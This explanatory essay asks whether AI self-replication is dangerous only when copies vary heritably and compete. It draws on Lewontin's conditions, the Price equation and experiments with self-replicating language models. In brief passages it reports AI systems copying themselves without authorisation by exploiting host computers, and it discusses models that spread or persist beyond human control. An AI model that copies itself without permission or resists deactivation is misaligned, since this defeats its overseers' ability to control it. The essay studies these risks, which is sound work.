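# Heritable variation and selection as the test of dangerous AI replication

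## Copying and evolving: the question and its background

Replication, or copying, means making a new running or stored instance of an AI system, whether or not it is identical to the original. Many proposals for governing AI would forbid AI systems from replicating on their own. One argument from evolutionary biology is that these rules restrict the wrong thing, because copying alone does little harm. On this view, the danger begins when copies differ, pass their differences on to their own copies, and compete, since selection can then favour traits that nobody chose.

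Suppose a company runs ten thousand identical instances of one model. Something close to this happened in September 2026, when mathematicians at OpenAI set 10,000 autonomous agents, running on an unreleased model, to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that the equations can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that the agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to write it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

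Around 1990, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a computer system in which programs copied their own code with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Shorter programs that copied faster spread through the machine. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes the parasites that appeared next, which needed other programs in order to reproduce.

It is unclear which of the two a ban on self-replication should target. The company makes far more copies, but its ten-thousandth instance is the same model as its first, whereas Tierra filled up with programs that Ray never wrote. Asking who does the copying doesn't settle the question either. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant in 2030 that gets permission to speed up a slow internet connection and spawns seventeen copies of itself to do it.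 A literal rule against self-replication would prohibit this because the assistant makes the copies itself, even though all eighteen instances start out identical.

Lo and Zhao compare the OpenAI run to evolution because the agents tried many approaches, kept the promising ones and passed useful findings to later attempts. But the agents were varying and selecting approaches to a theorem, not AI systems, and a better approach does not change the model.

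### The parts of an AI system

"Copying an AI" can mean copying all of it or only some of its parts. An AI agent is a language model equipped to take actions as well as produce text. *Agentic Software* (2026) lists four components: the model, a set of tools, a memory, and a planning mechanism that breaks a user's request into steps. *SIA* (2026) uses a simpler division between the model's weights and everything around them, which engineers call the scaffold or harness.

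The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. They are stored in a file that a computer can copy exactly. The system prompt is fixed text that begins every call to the model and frames its task. Tools include code interpreters, databases, file systems and connections to other software. Ordinary program code routes the model's requests to the right tool. Short-term memory is the text the model is currently working with, and long-term memory is a store that outlasts the session.

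An AI agent's long-term memory can be as simple as a set of files. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), coding agents ran for 30 hours at a stretch, with instructions to treat the files in their workspace as their memory and to step back from time to time and revise them. At the start of each new session, software added the contents of two of the files, and summaries from a third, to the system prompt. Each agent therefore wrote part of the text that would steer its next session, while its weights stayed the same. Anyone who copies such an agent along with its folder gives the new instance whatever the old one wrote there.

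A copy of the weights alone is a model with no instructions and no history. Adding the system prompt gives the same assistant before it has any experience, and the memory files add that experience. A copy can also leave out the weights. The agents in *Is this machine playing?* used their models through the companies' cloud services and needed no specialised hardware of their own. Such an agent could put its prompt, memory and code on a second computer and keep calling the same model from there, provided it still had access to the service.

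Arbel and colleagues trace an AI's objectives to a mixture of sources, including pretraining, system prompts, user prompts and accumulated memories. Two instances with the same weights can therefore pursue different goals. For the purposes of evolution, a copy is exact when it matches the original in everything that later copies could inherit, so comparing weight files is not enough to show that a copy is exact.

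### Lewontin's conditions

Biologists have a short answer to the question of when a population evolves by natural selection. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- **Differential fitness.** Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
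- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

Fitness here means the expected number of working descendants that a variant leaves in a given environment. It does not measure quality, so a worse product is fitter if it is expected to leave more working descendants.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's 1970 principles perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Lewontin wrote in 1970 that a population will change while the principles hold, but he did not say there that a population that fails one of them cannot evolve. That stronger claim came in a 1985 restatement, reproduced in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, which calls the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient". An argument that exact copies are harmless because they cannot evolve depends on the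 1985 version.

Nothing in the list refers to genes or cells. Lewontin pointed out that the resemblance between parent and offspring could come from chromosomes, from material elsewhere in the cell, or from culture, and that the population would evolve in each case. One of his examples involves no organisms. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which copied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows RNA copying. With the chemical present, the resistant type doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Both doubled every minute without it. If the two types started in equal numbers and grew unchecked with the chemical present, the resistant type would outnumber the original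 by roughly forty thousand to one after an hour.

Lewontin also denied that natural selection requires scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Similarly, "competition" among AI copies does not require a shortage of processors, as long as one variant leaves more descendants than another because of its traits.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied the conditions to AI. AI agents could differ in their goals, their models of the world and their planning ability. Later agents resemble earlier ones when developers customise an existing version, or when agents design or imitate other agents. Agents that are more accurate or efficient are more likely to spread. Hendrycks adds that resemblance between generations is enough, without biological reproduction. Even a model that a company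 trains from scratch inherits something from earlier models, because engineers reuse architectures and datasets that worked before. If that is right, AI could evolve even if no AI system ever copied itself, and a ban on self-replication would not affect the process.

Populations can also meet the conditions to different degrees. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich call Lewontin's list a minimal definition and describe populations that fit it only marginally, including most computer viruses. These viruses spread at different rates but have no source of mutation, so selection can act only on the existing strains.

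The idea that machines might evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper, *The Press*. He predicted that machines would one day rule the world and keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs. The mathematician John von Neumann later worked out how a machine could reproduce. In his scheme, as Hintze (2026) explains in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, the machine carries a description of itself and uses it twice, first as instructions for building the offspring and then as text to copy into it. A change to the description can therefore alter the offspring and pass to later generations. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins called anything that gets copied a "replicator", genes being only one example, and distinguished replicators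 from their vehicles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes as the proximate targets of selection. In those terms, a weight file is a replicator and the running agent is its vehicle. By 1991 Farmer and Belin, whose essay Lo and Zhao discuss, had suggested that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. They expected that evolution to be far faster than biological evolution, because the organisms would pass on what they had learned and design their improvements instead of waiting for random ones.

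### The evolution criterion

The evolution criterion is the claim that AI replication is dangerous only when copies vary heritably and compete. As an argument about bans, it has four steps:

1. Exact copies of an AI system cannot adapt.
2. Copies that vary heritably and compete can adapt.
3. Adaptation that nobody directs is what makes replication dangerous.
4. So a ban should target evolution, and leave exact copying alone.

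"Adapt" here refers to a lineage, a chain of systems linked by descent, not to a single instance. An instance may learn a good deal while it runs, but if its copies inherit what it learned, they differ from the system that started the line, and the copying is no longer exact in the relevant sense. Step 1 therefore nearly follows from the definitions, and Hintze states outright that a language model that replicates by copying its own weight file does not evolve. Step 2 is Lewontin's result with AI systems in place of organisms. It covers only whether copies that meet its conditions can adapt, not how much or toward what.

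The argument depends on step 3, which makes two claims that can fail separately. The first is that evolution is *necessary* for danger, so replication is safe where copies do not evolve. A single disaster caused by identical copies would refute this claim, and such a disaster is easy to imagine, since identical copies of a harmful model would also be harmful. The second is that undirected evolution is *sufficient* for danger, so trouble follows wherever it happens. Tierra is an awkward case for this claim because it produced parasites that harmed nothing outside Ray's computer.

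The recommendation in step 4 depends on both claims, because exempting exact copying assumes that evolution is necessary for the danger, and forbidding undirected evolution wherever it occurs assumes that it is sufficient. The words "that nobody directs" distinguish evolution in which people choose the winners (the breeder scenario) from evolution in an open environment where variants spread without anyone choosing them (the ecosystem scenario). There is also a practical gap between steps 3 and 4, because even if evolution were the only danger, a regulator might find copying easier to see and stop.

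### Who comes closest to holding it

The strict "only when" version is a reconstruction. No writer in this debate states it, though several hold part of it.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry comes closest to claiming that evolution is necessary for AI replication to be dangerous. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that intelligence alone does not produce a desire for self-preservation or dominance. Either someone programs it in, or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it. He concludes that AI systems will not evolve such traits unless people let them "go feral" and reproduce in the wild without supervision. But if someone can program in these desires, AI can be dangerous without evolution, and Boudry accepts that people with bad intentions can breed AI for harmful purposes. He also thinks that self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be illegal, a rule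 that would cover agents that copy themselves without evolving.

Hendrycks argues that variation and selection are enough to make AI dangerous. Selection acts on systems that compete and vary, and selfish variants usually beat those that sacrifice themselves for others, so the most successful AI agents will probably have traits that people do not want. Hendrycks adds that careful developers cannot prevent this alone, because less careful ones will release agents that outcompete theirs. Boudry and Friederich do not think this follows for AI that people breed, but they accept that superintelligent systems could pose a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision. Hendrycks's argument does not imply that copies which never change are safe.

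Two shorter pieces focus on evolution. The biologist Rob Brooks (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, says the existential risk comes from AI variants that compete and replicate without oversight. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to carry out an "evolvability risk assessment" to determine when an AI deployment is evolvable enough to justify controls on its replication. This assessment resembles the criterion in the form of a test, but they would add it to existing risk management, not replace other checks with it.

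Both pieces respond to a 2026 article by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry on "evolvable AI". The abstract, which The Living Library reprinted, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The three authors reject the criterion, even though their subject is AI that evolves. They want absolute human control over AI reproduction, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The reason given in the release does not mention variation. It is that any system that replicates efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) maintains that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because breeders judge complex systems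 by their behaviour and can miss rare catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. The reply describes that copying as "not yet a consequence of evolution", but says it allows for a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

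## Heritable variation, and why exact copies do not evolve

Lewontin's conditions determine whether a population can evolve by natural selection, but they don't give the size of the change or cover populations that only partly meet a condition. George Price's equation handles both. It divides any change in the average value of a trait into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from differences between parents and offspring.

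### The Price equation

The trait can be anything that one can express as a number. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the equation as

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is a parent's value for the trait, and $\Delta z$ is the average value among its offspring minus its own. Relative fitness, $w$, is the parent's number of offspring divided by the population average. The selection term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$, is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The transmission term, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, is the average of $\Delta z$ weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

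Suppose that 10 of 100 copies of an AI system have a trait that lets them leave two descendants each, while the rest leave one. The next generation has 110 members, of which 20 carry the trait, so the trait's share rises from 10% to about 18.2%. To get this from the equation, let $z$ be 1 for copies with the trait and 0 for the rest. The average copy leaves 1.1 descendants, so relative fitness $w$ is about 1.818 with the trait and 0.909 without it. The covariance is the average of $w$ times $z$, minus the product of their averages: 0.1 × 1.818 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.0818. Every descendant matches its parent, so the transmission term is zero and the whole change of 8.2 percentage points comes from selection. After ten generations at this rate, about 99% of the population would have the trait.

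If all 100 copies are identical, selection cannot change the trait's share of the population. Gardner shows why by rewriting the selection term as the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. In the example, the slope is 0.909 and the variance is 0.09, which again gives 0.0818. Identical copies have zero variance, so the selection term is zero however fast they multiply. If all 100 have the trait, the next generation has 200 members and the share stays at 100%.

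The change is also zero if copies do not inherit the trait. Suppose the trait is running on a fast server, one server in ten is fast, and each new copy lands on a server at random. Copies on fast servers still leave twice as many offspring, so the selection term is still +0.0818. But only a tenth of any copy's offspring land on fast servers, whichever server the parent runs on. The average trait value therefore falls from 1 to 0.1 between parents on fast servers and their offspring, and rises from 0 to 0.1 between the other parents and theirs. Weighted by fitness, the transmission term is 0.1 × 1.818 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 0.909 × 0.1, or −0.0818, which exactly cancels the selection term.

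The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it cannot predict anything by itself. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballers' joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent, and replies that someone who has never seen football needs to know that. The equation defines selection for any population, biological or not, so anyone who claims that a population of AI systems is evolving by natural selection has to show that the selection term for that population is not zero.

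Selection also uses up the variation it acts on. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives a version of a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher: without mutation, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. In the example, the average rises from 1.1 descendants per copy to about 1.18. When every copy has the trait, the variance is zero and the average stops rising, so a population needs a supply of new heritable differences to keep adapting.

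### Copy fidelity and the error threshold

Computers can cut off that supply completely. A weight file is a long string of zeros and ones. The copying program reads each digit as one or the other and writes it afresh, so slight electrical noise in the original does not carry over the way hiss does when someone copies a tape. If a digit does flip, a checksum (a short number computed from the whole file) will almost certainly reveal it, and the computer can make the copy again. As Hintze notes, selection tends to lower organisms' mutation rates because most mutations with any effect are harmful, but chance and the resources needed for accurate copying keep those rates above zero.

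Too many errors also prevent adaptation. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen studied molecules that copy themselves inaccurately, and found a limit on how much information such a molecule can keep. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, gives a simple version. If each of a sequence's $n$ units mutates with probability $\mu$, and each mutation lowers fitness by $s$ (where the maximum fitness is 1), then one round of copying lowers fitness by about $n\mu s$. If this loss exceeds 1, mutation destroys information faster than selection can preserve it, so the sequence can be no longer than $1/(\mu s)$. Eigen saw a paradox in this limit for the origin of life. Early molecules had no enzymes to correct copying errors, so they had to be short, but a short molecule has no room for the instructions to make such an enzyme.

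*Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) works out a case with sequences of 100 units, in which one favoured sequence reproduces ten times as fast as the others. The error threshold is about 0.0227 errors per unit. At that rate only about one copy in ten is error-free, which cancels the tenfold advantage. In a finite population the favoured sequence can survive for a while above the threshold. According to *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011), its expected survival time grows by several orders of magnitude once the mutation rate drops below the threshold.

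These formulas do not give a reliable safe or dangerous error rate for a weight file of a given size. According to the 2017 analysis, the tolerable error rate is inversely related to length only when one sequence is superior and all the rest are equally poor. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* found no significant correlation between genome size and the critical mutation rate in small self-copying programs. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, cites a proof by Wagner and Krall that an error threshold exists only if no mutation is lethal. Many changes to a computer program are lethal in the sense that the program no longer runs.

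Lethal mutations can still wipe out a population. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, distinguish this from crossing the error threshold, using a model with two types, one fitter than the other. Each type's success depends on its number of offspring multiplied by the fraction that escape mutation. Suppose the fitter type has three offspring and the other has two, and the fitter type mutates twice as often. When the second type's mutation rate passes 25%, the fitter type disappears and the second replaces it, which is Eigen's error catastrophe. When the rate passes 50%, the second type can no longer replace itself, and the population dies out.

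The biologist George Williams, whom Frank quotes, gave a broader condition. He defined a gene as hereditary information for which selection is several or many times stronger than the rate at which the information changes on its own. This definition applies to prompts and weight files as well as DNA, and it allows for imperfect copying as long as the copies are accurate enough.

### Reproducing language models

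In experiments published in November 2026, Hintze tested whether language models can meet these conditions. Researchers have evolved neural networks for decades, but an outside program has usually done the copying and mutating. Hintze had the models' own output produce the copies. The paper distinguishes five modes of reproduction, which differ in what a copy inherits and where variation comes from.

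| Mode | What the copy inherits | Source of variation | Cost of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | None | A file copy |
| Retraining from an inherited text | The text | Errors in writing out the text | Training a small model |
| Copying and mutating the weights | The weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy |
| Teaching | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Days on a graphics processor |
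| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training data | Changes to the training data | One fine-tuning run |

Other researchers had already demonstrated the first mode, in which all the copies are of one file, so both terms of the Price equation are zero. Hintze tested the next three modes but not the last.

In the retraining experiments, models passed on a short text, which Hintze calls the genome. As in von Neumann's scheme, the computer used this text both as a program that trained a new model from scratch and as training data, so the new model learned to reproduce the text. Language models choose each symbol at random according to its probability, so the new model sometimes wrote a wrong one, and these errors were the mutations. The experiments ran in a sandbox with no network access, where offspring could not read their parents' weight files.

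Program code proved brittle in the first lineage. Of the 20 offspring that Hintze sampled in each of three generations, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and none of the altered ones worked. To test whether mutations could be inherited at all, Hintze added a passage that the models copied but the computer never executed. One copying error there changed "ever" to "evs.", and all 20 of the mutant's children inherited it, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

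Hintze then deliberately built a bad copier, which made exact copies only about 5.5% of the time, and let it evolve in a population of 100. Each model had the same computation budget and used whatever remained after its own training to make offspring. Hintze drew the next generation of 100 at random from the pooled offspring and set no other standard of success. In the first three generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked. By generation 16, exact copying had reached 92%, and all 88 working models descended from the ancestor through the same two mutations, which had changed how well a new model memorised its text.

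This is selection on heritable variation in a language model, though the trait that improved was replication itself. An earlier trial, in which Hintze chose parents only by how fast they replicated, shows why fitness should be measured by the number of working descendants. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

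Selection for something other than copying worked in one lineage. Its text contained 64 letters that controlled an agent in a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. It also carried a mechanism that varied about four of those letters per copy and mostly left the rest of the text alone. Hintze sampled 20 offspring at each step and continued from the best-scoring one that could reproduce. The score rose from 0.475, no better than chance, to a perfect 1.0 in 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. In another lineage, Hintze included 100 facts that had no effect on success. After 300 steps, 26 of them had mutated and the model answered only 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

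Mutating the weights directly went much worse. Each model had 10,761 weights and wrote a program that copied them with random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, judging the models by their success in the same block-catching game. About one weight changed in each copy at the highest rate, and about one in every thirty copies at the lowest. The surviving models improved from 50% to an average of 57 to 60% and then stalled. Most populations died out at the highest rate, because mutations broke the copying program faster than selection could remove the damage. These were extinctions in Bull and colleagues' terms, since no sturdier type took over.

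Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because a mutation, which arose independently in each, disabled the instruction that mutated the weights. For 20 generations no child differed from its parent in any weight. A model that copies exactly has an advantage here because none of its children are broken. Hintze tried to prevent exact copying by giving zero fitness to any child identical to its parent, and all 80 populations in that follow-up died out.

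For the teaching mode, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained model with 0.6 billion parameters, among the smallest available. A child with random starting weights trained on text the parent generated, learning to match the parent's predictions. The child also trained on the inherited text. After 2 billion tokens (word fragments), it had recovered about a third of the parent's margin over chance on a set of benchmarks. The inherited text was passed on more successfully, and after about 1 billion tokens most of the child's own offspring texts worked.

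In the Price equation, teaching has a large negative transmission term for knowledge, meaning that the child knows much less than its parent. The child kept more of the facts that its parent was surest of. More training would help, but it is uncertain how much. In Hintze's best fit, recovery levels off at about 41%, but a straight line fits the data equally well. Hintze measured only one generation and expects later ones to lose more. Training the child on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a consumer graphics card. Training 100 children, each for five times as long, would occupy one such card for about four and a half years.

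### Whether such evolution limits itself

Hintze suggests that Darwinian evolution in language models may limit itself. Selection favours lineages that copy more exactly, and a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero, at which point its lineage stops evolving. The twelve frozen populations are direct evidence for this, and the rise to 92% exact copying also supports it.

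The argument depends on most changes being harmful. That was true in the weight-mutating experiments because a random change was more likely to hit the copying program than the part that played the game. The block-catching lineage avoided this problem by varying only the game-playing letters, and it reached a perfect score while the weight-mutating populations stalled. Hintze also used different selection procedures for the two, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that where mutations fall matters at least as much as how many there are.

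The untested fifth mode would separate the two parts even more cleanly. A system would copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy, training it further on a modest set of data. Lineages would inherit that data and vary it. Reproduction would use an ordinary file copy, so changes to the data would not directly damage reproduction. The copy would also start with everything its parent had learned, avoiding the main loss in the teaching experiment, and would require one fine-tuning run instead of training from scratch.

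Selection may still favour lineages that never change, depending on what fine-tuning does to the average copy. If most changes to the training data make the copies worse, a lineage that leaves its data alone will have fewer failed descendants, and Hintze's argument still applies. If fine-tuning usually improves the copies, a lineage that stops fine-tuning will lose to those that continue. No experiment has settled this. Hintze lists projects that have some of the necessary elements, including models that write their own fine-tuning data, but knows of none in which a lineage inherits training data, mutates it and undergoes selection on it.

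Hintze would call the fifth mode "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, because the lineage inherits changes it has acquired. The distinction matters for Hintze's main question, whether language models meet a Darwinian definition of life, but much less for the evolution criterion, which applies however the heritable differences arise.

A lineage can freeze itself by switching off its own mutation, but it cannot stop a developer from fine-tuning one of its copies. Two frozen lineages with different weights also still differ heritably. If they share an environment, selection can favour one until it is the only one left, much as it can among computer viruses that never mutate.

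### Where heritable differences arise

Most variation among today's AI systems comes from developers. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and every later copy carries the change. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model frozen, so people can copy and exchange it separately. A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one, so the new model has more than one parent, loosely as in sexual reproduction. Hintze cites experiments that use each of these methods in evolving populations. In one, fine-tuning serves as the mutation, and in another, adapters evolve on a frozen model.

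Text is easier to vary than weights. Drawing on examples from Müller and colleagues, Boudry notes that AI developers already run repeated cycles of variation and selection on system prompts, user prompts and full models. People set the benchmarks in these cycles and decide what gets copied. A system prompt passes to every instance that starts with it. What a user types usually disappears at the end of the session, so it becomes heritable only if someone saves it and uses it again.

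Müller and colleagues describe replication with heritable variation as an ability that AI systems might gain as they become more capable. An agent that can copy itself together with its memory files already has a weak form of this ability, because its copies inherit those files.

Williams's definition helps separate useful variation from noise. If an agent rewrites its memory from scratch in every session, its descendants soon lose the notes that made their ancestor successful, and selection has little to act on. A paragraph in a system prompt that is copied a thousand times almost unchanged, with an occasional new sentence, is much better material for evolution. A system that changes all the time can therefore be less evolvable than one that changes rarely. Rana and Singh want evolvability assessments to examine the agentic system around a model as well as the model, which makes sense when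 a prompt or a memory file can be the part that evolves.

AI systems also design successors. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code, test the resulting variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. AIDE², a research agent, also rewrites its own code and evaluates the results. In both systems, the differences between parent and offspring come from the AI's own edits, not from copying errors or a human developer.

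### Inherited learning and directed design

A random mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. AI lineages can favor useful changes through inherited learning and deliberate design, as Farmer and Belin foresaw. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to compare the speeds of three kinds of evolution. Under what they call Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its inherited behaviour and only the lineages' shares of the population change. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. Under agent-directed evolution, each agent generates several variants of its behaviour, an evaluator picks the best, and learning continues from that variant. The agent also chooses how many variants to try.

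In the model, the environment is in one of two states in each generation, and individuals choose between two actions. Only those whose action suits the state reproduce. A lineage grows fastest if the fraction of its members choosing the first action, $f$, equals the probability $p$ of the state that rewards it. Otherwise it loses expected growth, by an amount that Lo and Zhao call growth regret:

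$$R = p \log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

They then change the environment so that $p$ goes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is now best, and the others still behave in the old way, which has a regret of about 0.081. Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation. In the agent-directed case, a single variant first closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half.

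Across 200,000 simulated histories, regret took an average of about 145 generations to fall to 1% of its starting value under Darwinian evolution, 22 under Lamarckian evolution and 6.2 under agent-directed evolution. With ten variants per generation instead of one, the agent-directed average fell to 3.9.

Much of the Darwinian delay comes from how rare adapted individuals are at the start. Regret took 125 of the 145 generations to fall to 10%, while the adapted lineage grew from one in 10,000. In the long run, regret falls only slightly faster under Lamarckian evolution (about 19% per generation) than under Darwinian (about 15%), but much faster under agent-directed evolution (about 56%). If learning closed less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution would be slower than Darwinian in the long run. If no individual had the right behaviour at the start, the Darwinian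 population would never adapt, because Lo and Zhao's model has no mutation.

The ranking also follows partly from the model's assumptions. Learning always moves behaviour towards the new optimum, every variant is an improvement, and the evaluator always identifies the best one. Random mutation has none of these advantages. The results therefore show how much faster adaptation becomes if learning and search are reliable, but not how reliable they are in actual AI systems. The results are also in generations, not hours, and a generation that includes training takes longer than one that only copies a file.

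Learning can change a population even when it has no variation. If every copy is identical, learns the same thing and passes it on, the selection term in the Price equation is zero, but the transmission term is not. The average behaviour changes from one generation to the next, and if the learning is sound, it moves towards what works. In Lo and Zhao's model, learning alone brings a population to the optimum when all individuals start with the same outdated behaviour. The copying is no longer exact, but the lineage has adapted without competition between variants, so a rule that covers only competing variants would not cover this change.

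Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors does not assume that changes are improvements. DNA mutations are usually small, and a later mutation can reverse an earlier one. An AI system could design a successor that has little in common with it, and the lineage would be very unlikely to return to the earlier design. Harris therefore models AI evolution as a tree whose branches never rejoin. People control fitness by deciding how much computation each program's descendants receive, but the programs determine which successors they propose. Without further assumptions, average fitness need not rise, because a program can design successors that are worse than itself.

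## Competition, and who does the selecting

Under the evolution criterion, replication is dangerous only if variants compete. Variants can compete without any shortage, as Lewontin's bacteria do in plentiful broth, but when a resource is scarce, more copies of one variant mean fewer copies of another.

### What scarcity adds

Suppose 99 copies of an AI system belong to a variant that doubles in each generation, and one copy belongs to a variant that triples. If resources are unlimited, the fast variant's share of the population after $t$ generations is

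$$\frac{3^t}{3^t + 99 \times 2^t}$$

The fast variant's share reaches one half when $1.5^t = 99$, or after about 11.3 generations. At generation 11 there are 177,147 fast copies and 202,752 slow ones, and one generation later the fast ones are ahead. Both variants are still growing, and by generation 11 the slow one has about two thousand times as many copies as it started with.

Now suppose the available computers have room for only 100 copies. Each slow copy still produces two offspring and the fast copy three, but only a random 100 of the 201 offspring get places. A slow copy now leaves 0.995 surviving offspring on average, just under the one it needs to replace itself, while the fast copy leaves about 1.49. As the fast variant spreads, each offspring's chance of getting a place drops, and the slow copies fall further below replacement.

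Leaving chance aside, the shares change exactly as they did with unlimited resources, because fitness in the Price equation is relative to the average and filling the places at random cuts every copy's expected offspring by the same proportion. The absolute numbers are very different. After 23 generations, the slow variant makes up less than 1% of the population in both cases, but that is about 830 million copies with unlimited resources and less than one copy on average with 100 places, where the slow variant soon dies out.

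Luck also matters more when places are scarce. With unlimited resources the fast variant cannot disappear, but when places are limited, each of the first fast copy's three offspring has a roughly even chance of getting one. The variant therefore has about a one in eight chance of disappearing in the first generation, and about a one in four chance of dying out before it becomes common.

Selection can increase a variant's share of the population without scarcity, but scarcity makes that growth displace other variants. Displacement is harder to reverse. People can go back to a careful variant that a reckless one has merely outgrown, but if the reckless one has taken every available place in the population, they can go back only if someone kept the careful variant's files.

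In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) kept a population fixed at 20 agents, which initially differed only in their system prompts and solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents replaced it. In a market that charged agents for the text they produced, an average of only 1.3 of the 20 founding lineages survived, and in eight of ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder. In a control condition, the program removed two agents per round at random and replaced them with copies of randomly chosen agents. Turnover was almost the same, but an average of 6.7 lineages survived. Random replacement in a fixed-size population was enough to eliminate two-thirds of the founding lineages, and selection eliminated most of the rest.

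### Selection without reproduction

A population can undergo a kind of selection even if nothing in it reproduces. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of each of two models and never starts another. Each month its staff shut down 10% of the first model's instances but only 5% of the second's, because the second is harder to remove from daily work. After a year, 282 instances of the first model and 540 of the second remain, so the second model's share has risen from 50% to 66% without any copying. Hendrycks describes a similar pair of AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other tightly integrated into daily operations. Selection through persistence alone is limited, because the population only shrinks and no new variants appear.

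Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, simulated a population that renews itself without parents. They were interested in the origin of life, when chemicals may have formed repeatedly in the pores of sea-floor rocks before anything could reproduce. In the simulation, the environment produces units of two types, A and B. At regular intervals the simulation destroys every unit, so no unit can be the parent of a later one. But each A unit changes its surroundings in a way that makes other A units more likely to form there, and the change remains after that unit is destroyed.

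In one simulation, B started with twice A's rate of production but had no effect on its surroundings. With unlimited resources, A made up 83% of the population after two of these extinctions. A also came to dominate when resources were limited, and in another simulation it did so even though each B lasted twice as long. Papale and colleagues replace heredity with "memory", which means that the mix of variants stays fairly stable over time, whatever the cause. Reproduction is one source of memory, and a lasting change to the environment is another.

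A rule about copying could miss evolution that happens through reused architectures and datasets. If Papale and colleagues are right, it could also miss evolution that happens through a model's surroundings. When a developer deletes a successful model and trains the next one from scratch, customers are still used to the old model's manner, other software is still written to work with it, and tests are still designed around its strengths. All of these make the new model more likely to resemble the old one. An inspector looking for copies would find none, yet over several product cycles the models could drift towards the traits that kept their predecessors in use.

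The result depends partly on how Papale and colleagues define Darwinian evolution: any change in the mix of variants that comes from interactions with the environment that affect fitness. Biologists who require parents and offspring wouldn't call this Darwinian evolution. The simulation introduces no mutations, so it shows one existing type replacing another, not improvements accumulating gradually. For AI, this route would also be slow, because each round takes a full training run instead of a file copy.

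### Markets and armies as selectors

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, and that it works through companies and governments. He expects agents to vary because militaries, companies and private users have reason to adapt a general model to their different needs. Developers then build on or imitate the agents that sell, some of which may only appear useful.

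His example of web browsers shows how this can happen without any program copying itself. Internet Explorer worked less and less well with newer websites, and people stopped using it. Microsoft issued its final version in 2022 and moved to Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Google Chrome. Chrome's design therefore spread both through people who installed Chrome and through a competitor that adopted its technology.

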